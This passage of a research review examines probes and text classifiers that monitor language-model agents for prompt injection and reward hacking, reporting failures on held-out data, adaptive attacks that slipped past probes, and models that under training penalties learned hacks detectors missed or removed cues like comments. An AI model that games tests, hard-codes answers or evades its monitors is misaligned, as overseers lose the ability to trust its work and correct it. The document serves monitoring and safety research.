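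Fomin counts a feature as a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. Among the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 counted as shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B (28%) and 22 on Gemma-3-27B (44%). The share depends heavily on the cut-off, ranging on Llama from 14% at 0.3 to 56% at 0.7.

Some shortcuts would be hard to find with simpler methods because they look like good evidence of an attack. Six of the 14 shortcuts on Llama were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts as on benign ones. One of these six kept only 3% of its weight when a single dataset was missing.

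Low retention doesn't prove that a feature is misleading, though. Mosscap accounts for six of the 14 shortcuts and also supplies the benchmark's password-extraction attacks. A feature that represents a request for a password could lose most of its weight without Mosscap because the remaining data would contain few such requests.

The shortcuts don't explain the drop in AUC either. When Fomin removed all 14 from the probe, its AUC on held-out datasets changed by only 0.1 points, because other features carried much the same information. Information about which dataset a prompt came from is spread widely through the model's activations. A classifier trained to identify the dataset was right 96.6% of the time using SAE features and 89.1% using raw activations, compared with about 6% for guessing.

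### Attempts to close the gap

Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and none came close to closing the gap:

| Remedy | Change in held-out performance (points) |
|---|---|
| Give small datasets more weight | −1.0 |
| The same, more gently | −0.5 |
| Balance the kinds of attack | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and benign examples | 0.0 |
| Penalise representations that identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
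| Remove the shortcut features (Gemma-3-27B) | +0.7 |

The most informative of these experiments removed the 16 directions that identify datasets. Removing 16 random directions made almost no difference, so the loss was specific to the dataset directions. Removing those raised detection by 21.4 points on LLMail, a dataset of email injections, but lowered it by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. The dataset directions seem to carry some information about attacks as well, so deleting them to remove the dataset information will also damage the information about attacks.

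Changing the prompt has helped somewhat more. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) adds a short instruction after the user's message, asking the model to classify the message as malicious or benign. The probe reads the activations at the end of that instruction, and the system then discards the instruction so the model's answer doesn't change. On nine held-out attack datasets, this raised the average AUC by 3.8 points on Llama-3.1-8B, 3.2 on Gemma-4-12B and 0.6 on Qwen3.5-9B, where there was less room to improve.

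The meaning of the labels hardly affected these rankings. Asking Llama to classify messages as "A" or "B", with no explanation of either, still improved them by 3.6 points. The meaning did matter at a strict threshold that flags 1% of benign prompts. At that threshold, the share of attacks that the Llama probe caught rose by 19.6 points with the real labels and fell by 8.4 points with "A" and "B". David and Fomin don't claim that their probe detects harmfulness itself, and they tested only chat-style prompts, not agents' tool results.

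### Would a text classifier do better?

Probes can still be useful after an 8-point drop if the alternatives are worse. Fomin compared the Llama-3.1-8B probe, always tested on held-out datasets, with three monitors that process only text. PromptGuard 2 is a small Meta classifier for jailbreaks and prompt injections, and LlamaGuard 3 is a larger Meta model for harmful conversations. The third monitor was Llama-3.1-8B itself, prompted to judge whether the input was safe. In each column, the probe's threshold gives it the same false alarm rate as the text monitor. Each cell shows the share of attacks caught by the text monitor, then by the probe.

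| Attack | PromptGuard 2 / probe (0.4% false alarms) | LlamaGuard 3 / probe (3.0%) | Prompted Llama / probe (4.4%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 36.7% / 45.8% | 97.4% / 63.9% | 85.8% / 67.0% |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5% / 20.4% | 28.9% / 55.6% | 60.0% / 62.7% |
| Indirect injections | 37.3% / 20.5% | 27.4% / 60.4% | 7.1% / 64.9% |
| Injections in tool results | not applicable / 24.3% | not applicable / 87.9% | 21.5% / 94.5% |
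| Extraction of secrets | 100.0% / 11.5% | 15.2% / 54.1% | 31.8% / 63.4% |

The probe is much better than LlamaGuard and the prompted model at catching injections. But PromptGuard beats it on jailbreaks, indirect injections and extraction when both must keep false alarms very low. A detection rate can be misleading without the false alarm rate, as two other text classifiers built for prompt injection show. ProtectAI's caught 8% of indirect injections, with 4.2% false alarms. Deepset's caught nearly all of them, but also flagged 82.4% of benign prompts.

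The prompted model's result also depends on the prompt. With four different prompts, it caught between 11% and 93% of indirect injections. When prompted to act as a security analyst, it caught 93% but also flagged 91.1% of BIPIA's benign emails. A prompt with three worked examples was more practical. With it, the model caught 46.0% of injections with a 3.5% false alarm rate, while the probe caught 68.2% with a 3.4% false alarm rate.

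These monitors had different training data as well as different inputs, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of using activations. A fairer test would train a text classifier and the probe on the same datasets, then test both on the same held-out datasets.

### Harmless text in the style of an attack

Testing a probe on a held-out dataset can show that it fails, but not what it was responding to. To find that out, researchers need to change one property of the text and keep the rest fixed.

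Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested probes for harmful requests on unfamiliar datasets. They trained each probe on one harmful dataset and one benign dataset. Accuracy was at least 98% on new examples from the same pair but much lower on other datasets. One of the Llama-3.1-8B probes caught only 41.7% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and 29.0% of those in HarmBench. Fomin's probe on the same model, trained on far more varied data, caught 90.8% and 42.8%, respectively. Much of that advantage came from training on one of these two similar datasets when testing on the other. When both were left out of training, the share of harmful requests Fomin's probe caught fell from 71.1% to 44.6%.

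Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o make harmful requests harmless while keeping their grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A Llama-3.1-8B probe trained on AdvBench still flagged about 79% of the rewritten AdvBench requests. When GPT-4o rephrased the same harmless content in a different style, the probe flagged only 4%, so it had learned how AdvBench phrases its requests.

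The probes had also learned to react to particular words. They raised false alarms 40–80% of the time on harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. A basic classifier that only counts words and short phrases was more than 95% accurate on most of the original dataset pairs, so a probe could score well on those pairs by detecting wording alone.

### An injected banner and its scrambled copy

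Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, applied the same kind of control to prompt injection. They studied an agent that operates websites using screenshots and text, and replayed 80 recorded browsing tasks through the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In one version of each task, a banner with a malicious instruction appeared on the screenshot at one step. A linear probe separated the banner steps from clean steps with an AUC of 0.998.

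The researchers then drew three other banners on the same screenshots, with the same position and size, and scored them with the same probe:

| Banner | AUC against clean steps | AUC of the malicious banner against this one |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction | 0.998 | – |
| Scrambled characters | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless command | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| Coloured box without text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

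The probe scored meaningless strings of characters as high as real attacks. An operator who saw only the 0.998 would think the probe detected malicious instructions, but a banner of gibberish in the same style would also have set off the alarm.

The probe may still be partly sensitive to meaning. It scored the malicious banner above the harmless command in 18 of 20 pairs, although Li and colleagues used only five different commands. It also does not respond to all text, since its AUC was only 0.537 for a harmless banner with a different colour, length and wording. It may be responding to how the attacks look, such as their punctuation and mixed capitals, which the scrambled text kept.

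In two other versions of the tasks, the injection was in a tool's result or in the structured text that describes a web page's elements. The probe was much weaker on these, with AUCs of 0.771 and 0.705. A classifier scored 1.000 on both using only four numbers: the step's position, the number of steps in the task, the prompt's length, and the difference in length between the prompt and the clean version of the same step.

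That perfect score shows that the experiment varied length along with malice, but not that the probe relied on length. The difference in length is zero for every clean step and positive for every injection, so it separates them by construction. Calculating it requires a clean copy of each step, which the probe didn't have and a real monitor wouldn't have either. In a more informative check, Li and colleagues replaced the injections with harmless text of roughly the same length. The AUC for ranking the real injections higher was only 0.355 and 0.362, meaning that the probe usually gave the harmless text the higher score.

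These results come from one model and 20 test tasks, each with one injected step. The 95% interval for the scrambled banner runs from 0.327 to 0.647, so the monitor may have a moderate ability to tell it from an attack. Li and colleagues added the controls after seeing the 0.998 score and present their conclusions as exploratory.

### Would more training data fix it?

Dong and colleagues responded that probes learn shortcuts partly because training sets are small. Li and colleagues had only 48 injected steps to train on, with 107,520 numbers describing each step, so a probe could find many accidental ways to separate the classes.

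To test this, Dong and colleagues trained probes on increasingly large samples of their agent data and compared each probe's AUROC on its training data with its AUROC on the strict test. They treated the gap as a sign of reliance on shortcuts. With small samples, the probe quickly fitted the training data but scored lower on the strict test. With 256 examples, the strict score was 0.909, and the gap continued to narrow as the sample grew. The probe trained on the most data also reached an AUROC of 0.965 on a mixture of two other agent benchmarks.

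This answers the worry about accidental patterns well. It is weaker against shortcuts that exist in both the training data and the test, such as the position and length regularities that Kale and Vishwanath found in AgentDojo, because those leave no gap. The strict test is also less strict than it looks, because two of its four attack templates reuse most of the wording of a training template.

More data helps most when it contains examples where the shortcut fails. Adding clean twins and harmless look-alikes to the training data greatly improved the probes that Kale and Vishwanath tested. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) found that the same approach worked for probes meant to detect whether a model is in an evaluation or in real use. Standard probes labelled over 94% of one set of real-use prompts as evaluations because the prompts were formatted like benchmarks.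 Probes trained on pairs that separated format from context learned to distinguish evaluation from real use.

### Predicting an action before it happens

A monitor that warns before an agent misbehaves would be more useful than one that describes what the agent has just read. *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* (Fomin, David and LeVi) tested whether three internal signals could give such a warning, each in a different family of models. All three looked promising at first but failed a stricter check.

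For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, the signal was the activation direction that separates a fine-tuned version of the model from the original. It separated the two versions perfectly (AUC 1.000), but it never reached its alarm threshold in 143 contexts recorded just before the model's turn, or in 342 cases where the model continued an unsafe response that the researchers had started. A direction can identify a fine-tuned model without predicting what that model will do. The reward-hacking monitor of Wilhelm and colleagues was also trained to tell two versions of a model apart, so it may have the same weakness.

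Researchers trained probes to predict Llama-3.1-8B's future behaviour from its activations at the last token of an unsafe opening. The activations identified the prompt's subject area almost perfectly (0.999), while the best probe for behaviour reached 0.801. Its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points higher than that of always guessing the more common outcome. A probe trained on one subject area and tested on another gave no improvement in five of six pairings. This suggests the probes had mostly learned which kinds of prompt tend to lead to unsafe behaviour.

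The researchers used emotion vectors, similar to those Anthropic tracked in its own models, on Gemma-3-27B in a scenario where an agent could commit blackmail. The readings fit the story. To see whether they also revealed a plan, the researchers compared two prompts that were identical up to a certain point. They found no difference in the activations before that point, as must be the case in a model whose tokens attend only to earlier ones. A later difference in the readings could therefore come from the new text rather than from a decision the model had already made. The effects of steering with emotion vectors also seemed less specific once the researchers compared them with the effects of steering towards cats, weather, sports and geography.

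These failures cover only three signals, and other work is more encouraging. In *Goal-Drift Probes*, linear probes predicted three steps ahead whether an agent would fail a simulated household task, with an AUC of 0.989. The AUC stayed at 0.939 or more after the researchers removed linear information about the step number from the activations. However, failing a task is easier to predict than choosing to misbehave, because an agent may already be lost several steps before it fails. A single probe score may also not be enough. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* found that changes in a probe's score over the whole of a model's reasoning predicted the model's future behaviour better than one score did.

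### Controls for a credible result

Each of these controls catches a particular way for a monitor to score well for the wrong reason:

- Hold out whole datasets and report the result for each. This catches a probe that recognises a dataset's format, and an average that hides a dataset on which the probe fails.
- Compare every attack with a harmless version that has the same length, position and appearance. This catches a probe that responds to any added text.
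- Test harmless commands and harmless sentences with alarming words. This catches a probe that responds to tone or vocabulary.
- Train a simple classifier on length, position and word counts. If it matches the probe, the test is too easy to show that the activations contribute anything.
- For a claim about future behaviour, compare runs that begin with the same prompt and end differently, as within-problem AUC does for reward hacking. This catches a probe that only recognises risky situations.
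- Repeat any steering experiment with random and unrelated directions. This catches an effect that almost any change to the activations would produce.

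## Do the monitors survive attackers and training that work against them?

Most results so far come from attacks that weren't designed to evade the monitor and from models that had finished training. But an attacker can rewrite an injection until it works. A developer can also use a monitor during reinforcement learning, taking reward away from whatever it flags. This discourages the hacks the monitor catches but may reinforce the ones it misses.

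### Attackers who keep rewriting

Dong and colleagues had a language model repeatedly rewrite injected tool results, keeping the versions that made the agent carry out the attack. Their exposure probes, which were not retrained, had an AUROC of 0.999 on Qwen3-8B and 0.992 on Gemma-4-31B. A second attack added a sentence telling the model not to encode its awareness of the injection, and the probes had AUROCs of 1.000 and 0.956, respectively.

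These scores are higher than the same probes got on ordinary attacks. The search kept rewrites that worked on the agent and did not use the probe's scores, so it did not favor text that the probe would miss. That makes it a weaker test of the probe than a search for attacks that evade detection. More forceful injections may even be easier to detect if the probe responds to directives, since the extra sentence in the second attack is another directive.

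Qin and colleagues gave BASIS a harder test by letting the attacker see its probes' scores, which an outsider normally couldn't. BASIS refuses an input only if one probe detects an injection and another predicts that the model will obey it. The attacker searched for text that would hijack the model and lower one of the two scores. Qin and colleagues tried two search methods against each probe, for four set-ups in total.

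Among ordinary attacks, 10% worked on the undefended model and 0.6% got past BASIS. In the worst adaptive set-up, which targeted the breach probe, 45 of 50 attacks worked on the undefended model and BASIS missed 12 of them, so 24% of all attacks succeeded. BASIS stopped every attack in the other three set-ups, but with only about 50 attacks in each, the true success rate could still be around 6%. All the tests used one model (Qwen3-8B), one task and one developer prompt. A search for attacks may also fail to fool a probe because the search is weak. Jiang and colleagues note that attackers in earlier research defeated probes by optimising directly against them, and their own detector hasn't been tested against a targeted attack of this kind.

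### Subtracting the monitor's score from the reward

Jiang and colleagues did test HackTrace, which reads an agent's activations while it writes code, as a penalty in training. Each attempt by Qwen3-8B earned

reward = R − λψ

where R is 1 if the program passes the visible tests and 0 otherwise, ψ is the detector's score between 0 and 1, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The agent couldn't edit the tests, but its prompt allowed hard-coded answers, so an easy hack was always available.

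At each of 120 training steps, the model made eight attempts at one problem. The training method, GRPO, then made attempts that earned more than the average reward of the eight more likely, and those that earned less than the average less likely.

Without a penalty, 82–91% of the passing solutions to new problems were hacks, compared with 1–5% with a penalty of λ = 2 or 10. Honest passes also rose from 5–8% of attempts to 27–32%, and honest passes that also satisfied the hidden tests rose from 3–6% to 16–19%.

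Weak penalties did much worse. The table shows results for a training set in which some problems had a wrong expected answer in their tests, so only a hack could pass them. The rewards are calculated from the detector's average scores during training, except for λ = 10, where the scores are assumed to be the same as for λ = 1.

| λ | Reward for a hack that passes | Reward for a failed attempt | Hacks among passing solutions | Honest passes among all attempts |
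|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 82% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | −0.08 | 81% | 10% |
| 1 | 0.11 | −0.05 | 30% | 23% |
| 10 | −7.9 | −0.5 | 3% | 27% |

At λ = 0.5 the detector worked, giving passing hacks an average score of 0.88, but a hack still received an average reward of 1 − 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.56. Failed attempts scored 0.16 on average and received 0 − 0.5 × 0.16 = −0.08. If two of the eight attempts are hacks and the other six are honest failures, the average reward is (2 × 0.56 − 6 × 0.08) / 8 = 0.08. Each hack's reward is 0.48 above that average, so training makes hacking more likely even though the detector caught both hacks.

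For a hack to earn less than a failure, 1 − λψ_hack has to be smaller than −λψ_fail, which means

λ > 1 / (ψ_hack − ψ_fail)

With scores of 0.88 and 0.16, λ has to be above about 1.4. A perfect detector would need λ above 1.

This arithmetic doesn't fully explain the results. At λ = 1, a hack still received slightly more reward than a failure, yet cheating fell to 30%, and to zero in the runs that continued past step 260. Jiang and colleagues also used the self-report probe as a penalty. At λ = 0.5, it penalised hacks less than HackTrace did, but cheating was lower (53% of passes, against 81% with HackTrace). They have no explanation for this difference.

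### What happened to the detectors

One detector failed after Jiang and colleagues used it as a training penalty with λ = 10. It was a text classifier that counts words and word pairs in the finished files. By step 240, its AUC on the model's own passing solutions had fallen from 0.96 to 0.14. Of 344 hacks, 339 scored below 0.5, and 46% of the passing solutions in training were hacks. The classifier had probably relied on comments that named the shortcut, which were common in the original hacks but missing from most of these, as most no longer had any comments. HackTrace, which played no part in that training, still flagged 96% of the hacks.

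Text-based detectors can also survive training against them. In the same experiment, the detector based on simple file features, including expected outputs copied into the program, held up for 240 steps as a penalty. Over the second half of training, 1.2% of passing solutions were hacks and 33% of attempts were honest passes, compared with 0.5% and 24.5% for the main version of HackTrace. Whether a detector survives seems to depend on whether the model can remove the cue and keep the hack. A model can easily delete a comment, but it can't easily hard-code an answer without writing that answer somewhere.

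A penalty can also fail by discouraging honest work. One version of the self-report probe deducted an average of 1.99 reward units from honest passing solutions late in the 120-step runs, when passing was worth only 1. The model increasingly submitted empty solutions, which rose from 41% of attempts at step 120 to 90% at step 360. By then it had stopped cheating, but honest passes had fallen to 2% of attempts, compared with 22% with HackTrace. The self-report probe did much better after Jiang and colleagues refitted it on corrected labels, so the problem was that probe's training rather than self-report as a method.

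### A probe penalty that worked, then didn't

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025), in *Steering RL training*, compared several ways to use a monitor without prompting the model to hack. Qwen3-4B solved programming problems, and a function, run_tests(), graded its code. The model could overwrite this function by defining its own version. It almost never did so before training, but after 200 training steps without a monitor, it hacked 79% of the time.

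They tried three interventions, with three runs of each:

- A penalty takes reward away from flagged attempts.
- Screening drops flagged attempts from the update, so the model learns nothing from them.
- Inoculation prompting tells the model during training that the hack is wanted, then removes that instruction afterwards, in the hope that the model will hack only when told to.

The probe penalty worked best among the methods a developer could actually use. No run with it learned to hack, even though the probe was only 80% accurate during training. A simulated monitor, made by flipping 10% of the true labels, was more accurate but still resulted in 15% hacking on average. One run in three learned the hack with probe screening, and two in three did with screening by a language model judge. Screening removes hacks but, unlike a penalty, doesn't discourage them. Even when screening used perfect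 labels, attempts to overwrite the function kept increasing as long as the code was also correct. Inoculation prompting gave modest protection that varied a lot between runs.

A year later, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) reported worse results for the probe penalty. The paper used the same model and loophole, but with ten runs of 400 steps for each method. Most runs with a probe penalty learned to hack, as did most runs with a judge penalty.

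The probes' training data probably explains much of the change. The 2025 probe was trained on hacks and honest answers to problems like those in the model's training, whereas the main 2026 probe was trained on other datasets. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on the model's hacks from three earlier unmonitored runs, it suppressed hacking again. HackTrace was also trained on data from the same model in the same environment. Its strong penalty was up to ten times the reward for passing, while the standard penalty in the 2026 experiment equalled that reward.

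The 2026 experiment also separates two ways in which a probe can fail. The model may come to write hacks that the probe would always have missed, or its activations may change so that the probe gives the same hack a lower score. To measure the change, the researchers put the same text through the original model and the trained one:

drift = score on the trained model − score on the original model

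If a hack scores 0.9 on the original model and 0.6 on the trained one, the drift is −0.3. In the runs with a probe penalty, hacks that the probe already missed spread first, and drift followed once hacking was common.

A low hacking rate doesn't mean that the probe can still be trusted. The probe built from earlier runs kept hacking down, but it drifted by an average of −0.32 in new runs that differed from the earlier ones only in their random seed, which mainly sets the order of the training data. That is about as much as the main probe's −0.24. The probe built from earlier runs didn't drift when the researchers repeated the exact runs that had supplied its training data, but few developers could afford to train a large model twice.

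Larger and more frequent penalties suppressed hacking better but came with more drift. At the highest setting, 40% of runs ended with the model giving only wrong answers, similar to the empty solutions in HackTrace's experiment. Screening with a probe avoided drift entirely, but some runs still learned hacks that the probe missed.

Without a monitor, 60% of runs learned to hack on the easiest problems, compared with 100% on the hardest. This is probably because a model gains less by hacking when it can solve more of the problems. In this set-up, passing earns 3, code that compiles earns 0.5, and a penalty subtracts 3. With a monitor that is right 90% of the time, a hack earns 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 on average, while an honest attempt earns about 1.25 if the model solves 35% of problems.

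### Should developers train against their monitors?

Monitors may not survive training against them, because a monitor stops being independent evidence once training depends on it. *Goodfire and training on interpretability* describes this risk using "The Most Forbidden Technique", in which a developer detects bad thoughts in a model's reasoning or activations and penalises them. The model learns to have the same thoughts where the detector misses them. This leaves the developer worse off, with the same behaviour and a monitor that no longer detects it.

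The post responds to Goodfire's *Intentional design*, which sets out the interpretability company's plan to use its tools to control what a model learns from each training example. The post's author accepts that choosing which parts of an update to apply may differ from penalising whatever a detector flags, but isn't sure the difference is enough.

Nanda (2026), in *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals*, defends the research without endorsing its use in the most advanced models. He doesn't know whether that would do more good than harm, but thinks it would be a mistake not to find out. He also sees little immediate risk, because changing the leading labs' training systems would be so much trouble. A commenter on the post doubted this and asked why it couldn't be done fairly simply in post-training. HackTrace's detector took only about 0.1 seconds of a 107-second training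 step, so any obstacle in that case is in the engineering around the detector.

Studies disagree about which ways of using a probe in training make it unreliable. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites a finding that a probe fitted before training stays largely reliable if its score affects the reward but no gradient passes through it. The score then changes how much an answer is rewarded, but training doesn't directly calculate how to change the activations to improve the score. Wong and colleagues also used only the score, but still saw drift. Leaving out the gradient may therefore reduce the danger, but it doesn't remove it.

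Another option is to read the activations from a frozen copy of the original model. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts et al., 2026) did this when using probes to reward Gemma-3-12B-IT for correcting its own false claims. The trained model can't improve its score by changing its own activations, because the probe never reads them, but it could still learn to write text that the probe scores incorrectly. The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but only 10 of those 58 percentage points came from the model making fewer false claims in the first place. The rest depended on the probes and corrections at run time.

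Developers could also keep a second monitor out of training and use it to check the first. That worked when HackTrace caught the hacks that the word-counting classifier had missed. It worked less well in the 2026 experiment by Wong and colleagues, where the judge used in training lost 43 points of accuracy and three other language models not used in training lost 30 to 34. Judges that read the same text can make the same mistakes, so the second monitor needs to work differently from the first.

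All of these experiments are small. The 2026 runs by Wong and colleagues used a 4-billion-parameter model that did not write out its reasoning. Most lasted 200 to 400 steps, and one setting continued to 800. HackTrace's runs on an 8-billion-parameter model lasted up to 360 steps. On a 14-billion-parameter model, HackTrace's penalty cut cheating from 96% of passing solutions to 4%, but that test stopped at 120 steps. Jiang and colleagues warn that stronger models or much longer training may lead to evasion sooner.

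## Can one monitor catch different kinds of attack?

Operators would rather run one monitor than build another for every new attack. Whether one is enough depends on how much the new attack differs from the monitor's training data. It may be a known attack in different words, a different attack of the same type, a known attack in a new environment or language, or another type of attack altogether. The largest change is from prompt injection to reward hacking, which can happen without an attacker.

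Most of the evidence comes from Dong and colleagues, whose probes detect exposure to injections, and Jiang and colleagues, whose detector HackTrace looks for reward hacking in code. Two other sources test bigger changes in the attacks. *WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) ran 12 existing detectors on attacks against web-browsing agents. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trained a detector on one kind of reward hack and tested it on others. The numbers in the table are AUCs.

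| What is new in the test | Prompt injection | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | 0.992 and 0.999 on rewritten injections | 0.96–1.00 with prompts that encourage hacking less |
| Attack of the same type | 0.934–0.979 on new templates, settings and system prompts | 0.99 on new hacks within the program, 0.76–0.82 on test tampering |
| Environment | 0.965 on two other agent benchmarks | 0.917 or 0.634, depending on the readout |
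| Language | 0.940 from English to Chinese, 0.953 from Chinese to English | No test |
| Type of attack | Most detectors fail on web attacks without explicit instructions | 0.55–0.62 between coding hacks and other kinds |
| From one problem to the other | No test found | No test found |

### Injections in other environments and languages

Dong and colleagues trained a Qwen3-8B probe on AgentDojo and applied it, without retraining, to about 15,000 examples from two other agent benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentDyn. It scored 0.965, close to its 0.976 on the strict AgentDojo test. As the training set grew, the score on the new benchmarks rose sooner than the score on the strict test, so the new benchmarks were a smaller change from the training data than the strict test was.

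Other probes may not transfer as well. Fomin's results on InjecAgent ranged from near-complete detection to none, depending on the model. AgentDyn is also a useful test of false alarms because, as Gupta and Tembey point out, it exposes defences that overreact to helpful instructions in outside content. Dong and colleagues report only a combined score for the two benchmarks, so it isn't clear how their probe handled those instructions.

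The language test used a Chinese copy of AgentDojo with the same structure, and probes trained on one language or both. A probe trained on English scored 0.975 on English and 0.940 on Chinese, while a probe trained on both scored 0.972 and 0.981. Transfer from Chinese to English remained effective across more layers than transfer from English to Chinese, and the paper doesn't explain why.

These scores show that the probe doesn't depend on particular English words. They are weaker evidence that it recognises injections in any language, because the Chinese copy has injections at the same points in the same tasks. Kale and Vishwanath showed how much position and length alone reveal about injections in AgentDojo, and translation preserves much of that information.

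Moving to other agents' transcripts cost the Qwen3-8B probe little, since the attacker's text is the same whichever model reads it.

### Hacks that were missing from training

Jiang and colleagues sort most hacks into three families: hard-coded programs, which print the expected outputs; special-cased programs, which contain general code plus branches that check for the visible test inputs; and test tampering, which changes the test file. To see whether HackTrace could detect an unfamiliar family, they retrained it without one family in the positive examples, or with runs from only one of their two settings (editable or read-only tests).

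| Hacks in the training data | Test tampering | Hard-coding | Special-casing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All families | 0.968 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| All except the family in the test | 0.764 | 0.992 | 0.999 |
| Only those from the other setting | 0.818 | 0.951 | 0.981 |

The scores of 0.992 and 0.999 are less impressive than they look because hard-coding and special-casing are so similar that training a detector on one is nearly the same as training it on the other. When a human annotator checked the labels, much of the disagreement was about which of these two categories a hack belonged to.

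The last row is a harder case. A detector trained where agents could edit the tests, and usually did so when they hacked, still recognised hacks inside the program. A detector trained on hacks inside the program did much worse where agents could edit the tests. Perhaps a detector trained on programs that contain the expected answers learns to respond to those answers, and an agent that deletes a test doesn't need to write them.

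Transfer also depends on how the detector combines its token scores. HackTrace's main readout, MultiMax, averages the eight highest. An alternative, the attention readout, learns how much weight to give each token. When both were trained only on runs with editable tests, MultiMax scored 0.959 on runs with read-only tests and the attention readout scored 0.671.

The two readouts swapped rank in a new environment. Jiang and colleagues applied both, unchanged, to short Python functions from MBPP, a set of basic programming problems. The prompt shows one test and hides the rest, and there is no test file to edit. The attention readout scored 0.917 and MultiMax 0.634. MultiMax's average output was 0.018 for hacks and 0.001 for honest solutions, so an alarm set at 0.5 would hardly ever have gone off.

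An operator could not have foreseen this from the original data, where Jiang and colleagues chose MultiMax because it did best in cross-validation. The 0.917 also calls for some caution, because the hacks and the honest solutions were written by differently trained copies of another model, Qwen3.5-4B. The detector could have been partly telling those copies apart, a problem that also affects the experiment by Wilhelm and colleagues.

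### Attacks that give no instruction

The injections discussed so far all tell the model to do something, but an attacker can also mislead an agent without giving it an instruction. In one attack in WAInjectBench, a seller slightly alters a product photo so that captioning software describes it in a way that suits the seller. In another, a website's owner plants a nearly invisible page element that gets the agent to enter the user's personal details. A form field with an ordinary label might be enough, since filling in forms is part of the agent's job.

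Liu and colleagues collected 991 malicious texts from prompt injection attacks. Two human annotators agreed that 601 contained an explicit instruction, leaving 390 that didn't. Some detectors caught explicit instructions with moderate to high accuracy but largely failed on the rest. Combining several detectors caught more attacks but raised slightly more false alarms. Some attacks still got past both the text and image detectors.

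None of the 12 detectors reads the browsing agent's own hidden states, so this isn't a direct test of probes like those of Dong and colleagues. But there is reason to expect the same weakness in those probes. The explanation that best matched their Qwen3-8B probe was that it responds to directives in tool results, and these attacks contain none. TaskTracker seems more promising because it looks for a change in the model's task, but its training data also consisted of inserted requests.

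Kulkarni's classifiers for gradual manipulation and the directions that Yu and colleagues used against injections had similar trouble with attacks from unfamiliar sources.

### From injection to reward hacking

None of the studies discussed here tested an injection probe on reward hacking, or a reward-hacking probe on injections. A first attempt would take fairly little work. Dong and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues both worked with Qwen3-8B. Dong's group has released its probing code, and Jiang's group has released its 173,561 labelled runs.

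Results on different kinds of reward hacking suggest that such a probe would struggle. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* compares three kinds: sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), padding answers because the reward favours length, and gaming the tests for code. Detectors trained on sycophancy and tested on padding, or the reverse, scored 0.75–0.77. When one of the two kinds was code gaming, the score was only 0.55–0.62.

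Reward hacking seems to spread from one kind of hack to another more easily than the ability to detect it does. Training a model to game code tests raised its sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%, although nothing rewarded sycophancy. Training it on sycophancy raised code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%. A developer who monitors only for the hack that training rewards could therefore miss other hacks the model has learned.

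None of these studies measured how well a probe trained on ordinary lies detects injections or reward hacks. Such a probe might be a better candidate for a general monitor, since many hacks involve passing off bad work as good. Jiang and colleagues compared HackTrace with a self-report probe that relies on a question about honesty, but they trained that probe on labelled reward hacks, so it doesn't test whether a probe for lying would transfer. *From Rebound to Remedy* comes closer, with directions for both deception and shortcuts, but the score it used to counter hacking during training came from the shortcut direction.

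The closest example of such a monitor is Anthropic's 2024 probe for sleeper agents, built from "yes" and "no" answers to a single generic question. It detected backdoors without any examples of them in its training data, though deliberately planted backdoors may be unusually easy to detect this way.

It is difficult to get a deception probe trained on one set of lies to work even on another set of lies. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them on three held-out deception datasets. The most heavily weighted directions appeared to encode surface features of the training data. But a small set of other directions transferred, and probes restricted to those performed nearly as well as probes trained on the new dataset.

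Finding those directions without labels from the new dataset is the hard part. Yoo and Skapars had a language model look at the texts that activate each direction most and least, and judge whether the direction represented deception in general. On a dataset about insider trading, this closed 78% of the gap between the scores of an ordinary probe and one trained on the new data. On a dataset about sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, it closed 25%. If those probes scored 0.60 and 0.90, closing 78% of the gap would mean a score of about 0.83.

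### Is there a shared signal?

Injections and reward hacks may share a signal because both lead the model away from the task it was given. A model that represents its task well enough to do it might also represent departing from it, whatever the cause. For Kimi-K3, the explanation that best fitted the exposure probe was a risk of following embedded instructions "rather than the user's original task". With few changes, that description would also cover a coding agent about to delete a test. Meek and colleagues also found that steering a model along its hacking direction made it write characters who lie more often, so at least part of that direction isn't about code.

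There are three main reasons to doubt that an ordinary probe would pick up such a signal:

- **Position.** The injection signal is strongest just before the model starts to write, and then weakens. HackTrace reads the tokens of the code itself, which don't exist yet when the injection probe gives its score.
- **Labels.** An agent that reads an injection and ignores it counts as positive for exposure, even though it never leaves its task. A reward-hacking label requires the agent to have tried something.
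- **Computation.** Noticing a command in a web page and writing a program that prints the expected answers are different jobs. If a model represents an injected command as the user's own, as Ye and colleagues found can happen, obeying it may not register as a departure at all.

Even the signal for prompt injection varies. The best explanation of the exposure probe differed between models, and Gupta and Tembey found that different signals work better for detecting failed attacks than for detecting successful ones. The signals for reward hacking and injection are unlikely to be more alike than the signals for different kinds of injection.

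Different kinds of attack may share a signal that a probe doesn't learn. A probe trained on injections can learn any feature that separates them from clean text, including many that have nothing to do with leaving the task. Training one monitor on several kinds of attack is more practical. When Jiang and colleagues added read-only runs to training data that had contained only editable tests, every readout scored at least 0.995 on the read-only runs, and scores on editable tests fell by at most 0.016.

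### Reading unspoken words with the Jacobian lens

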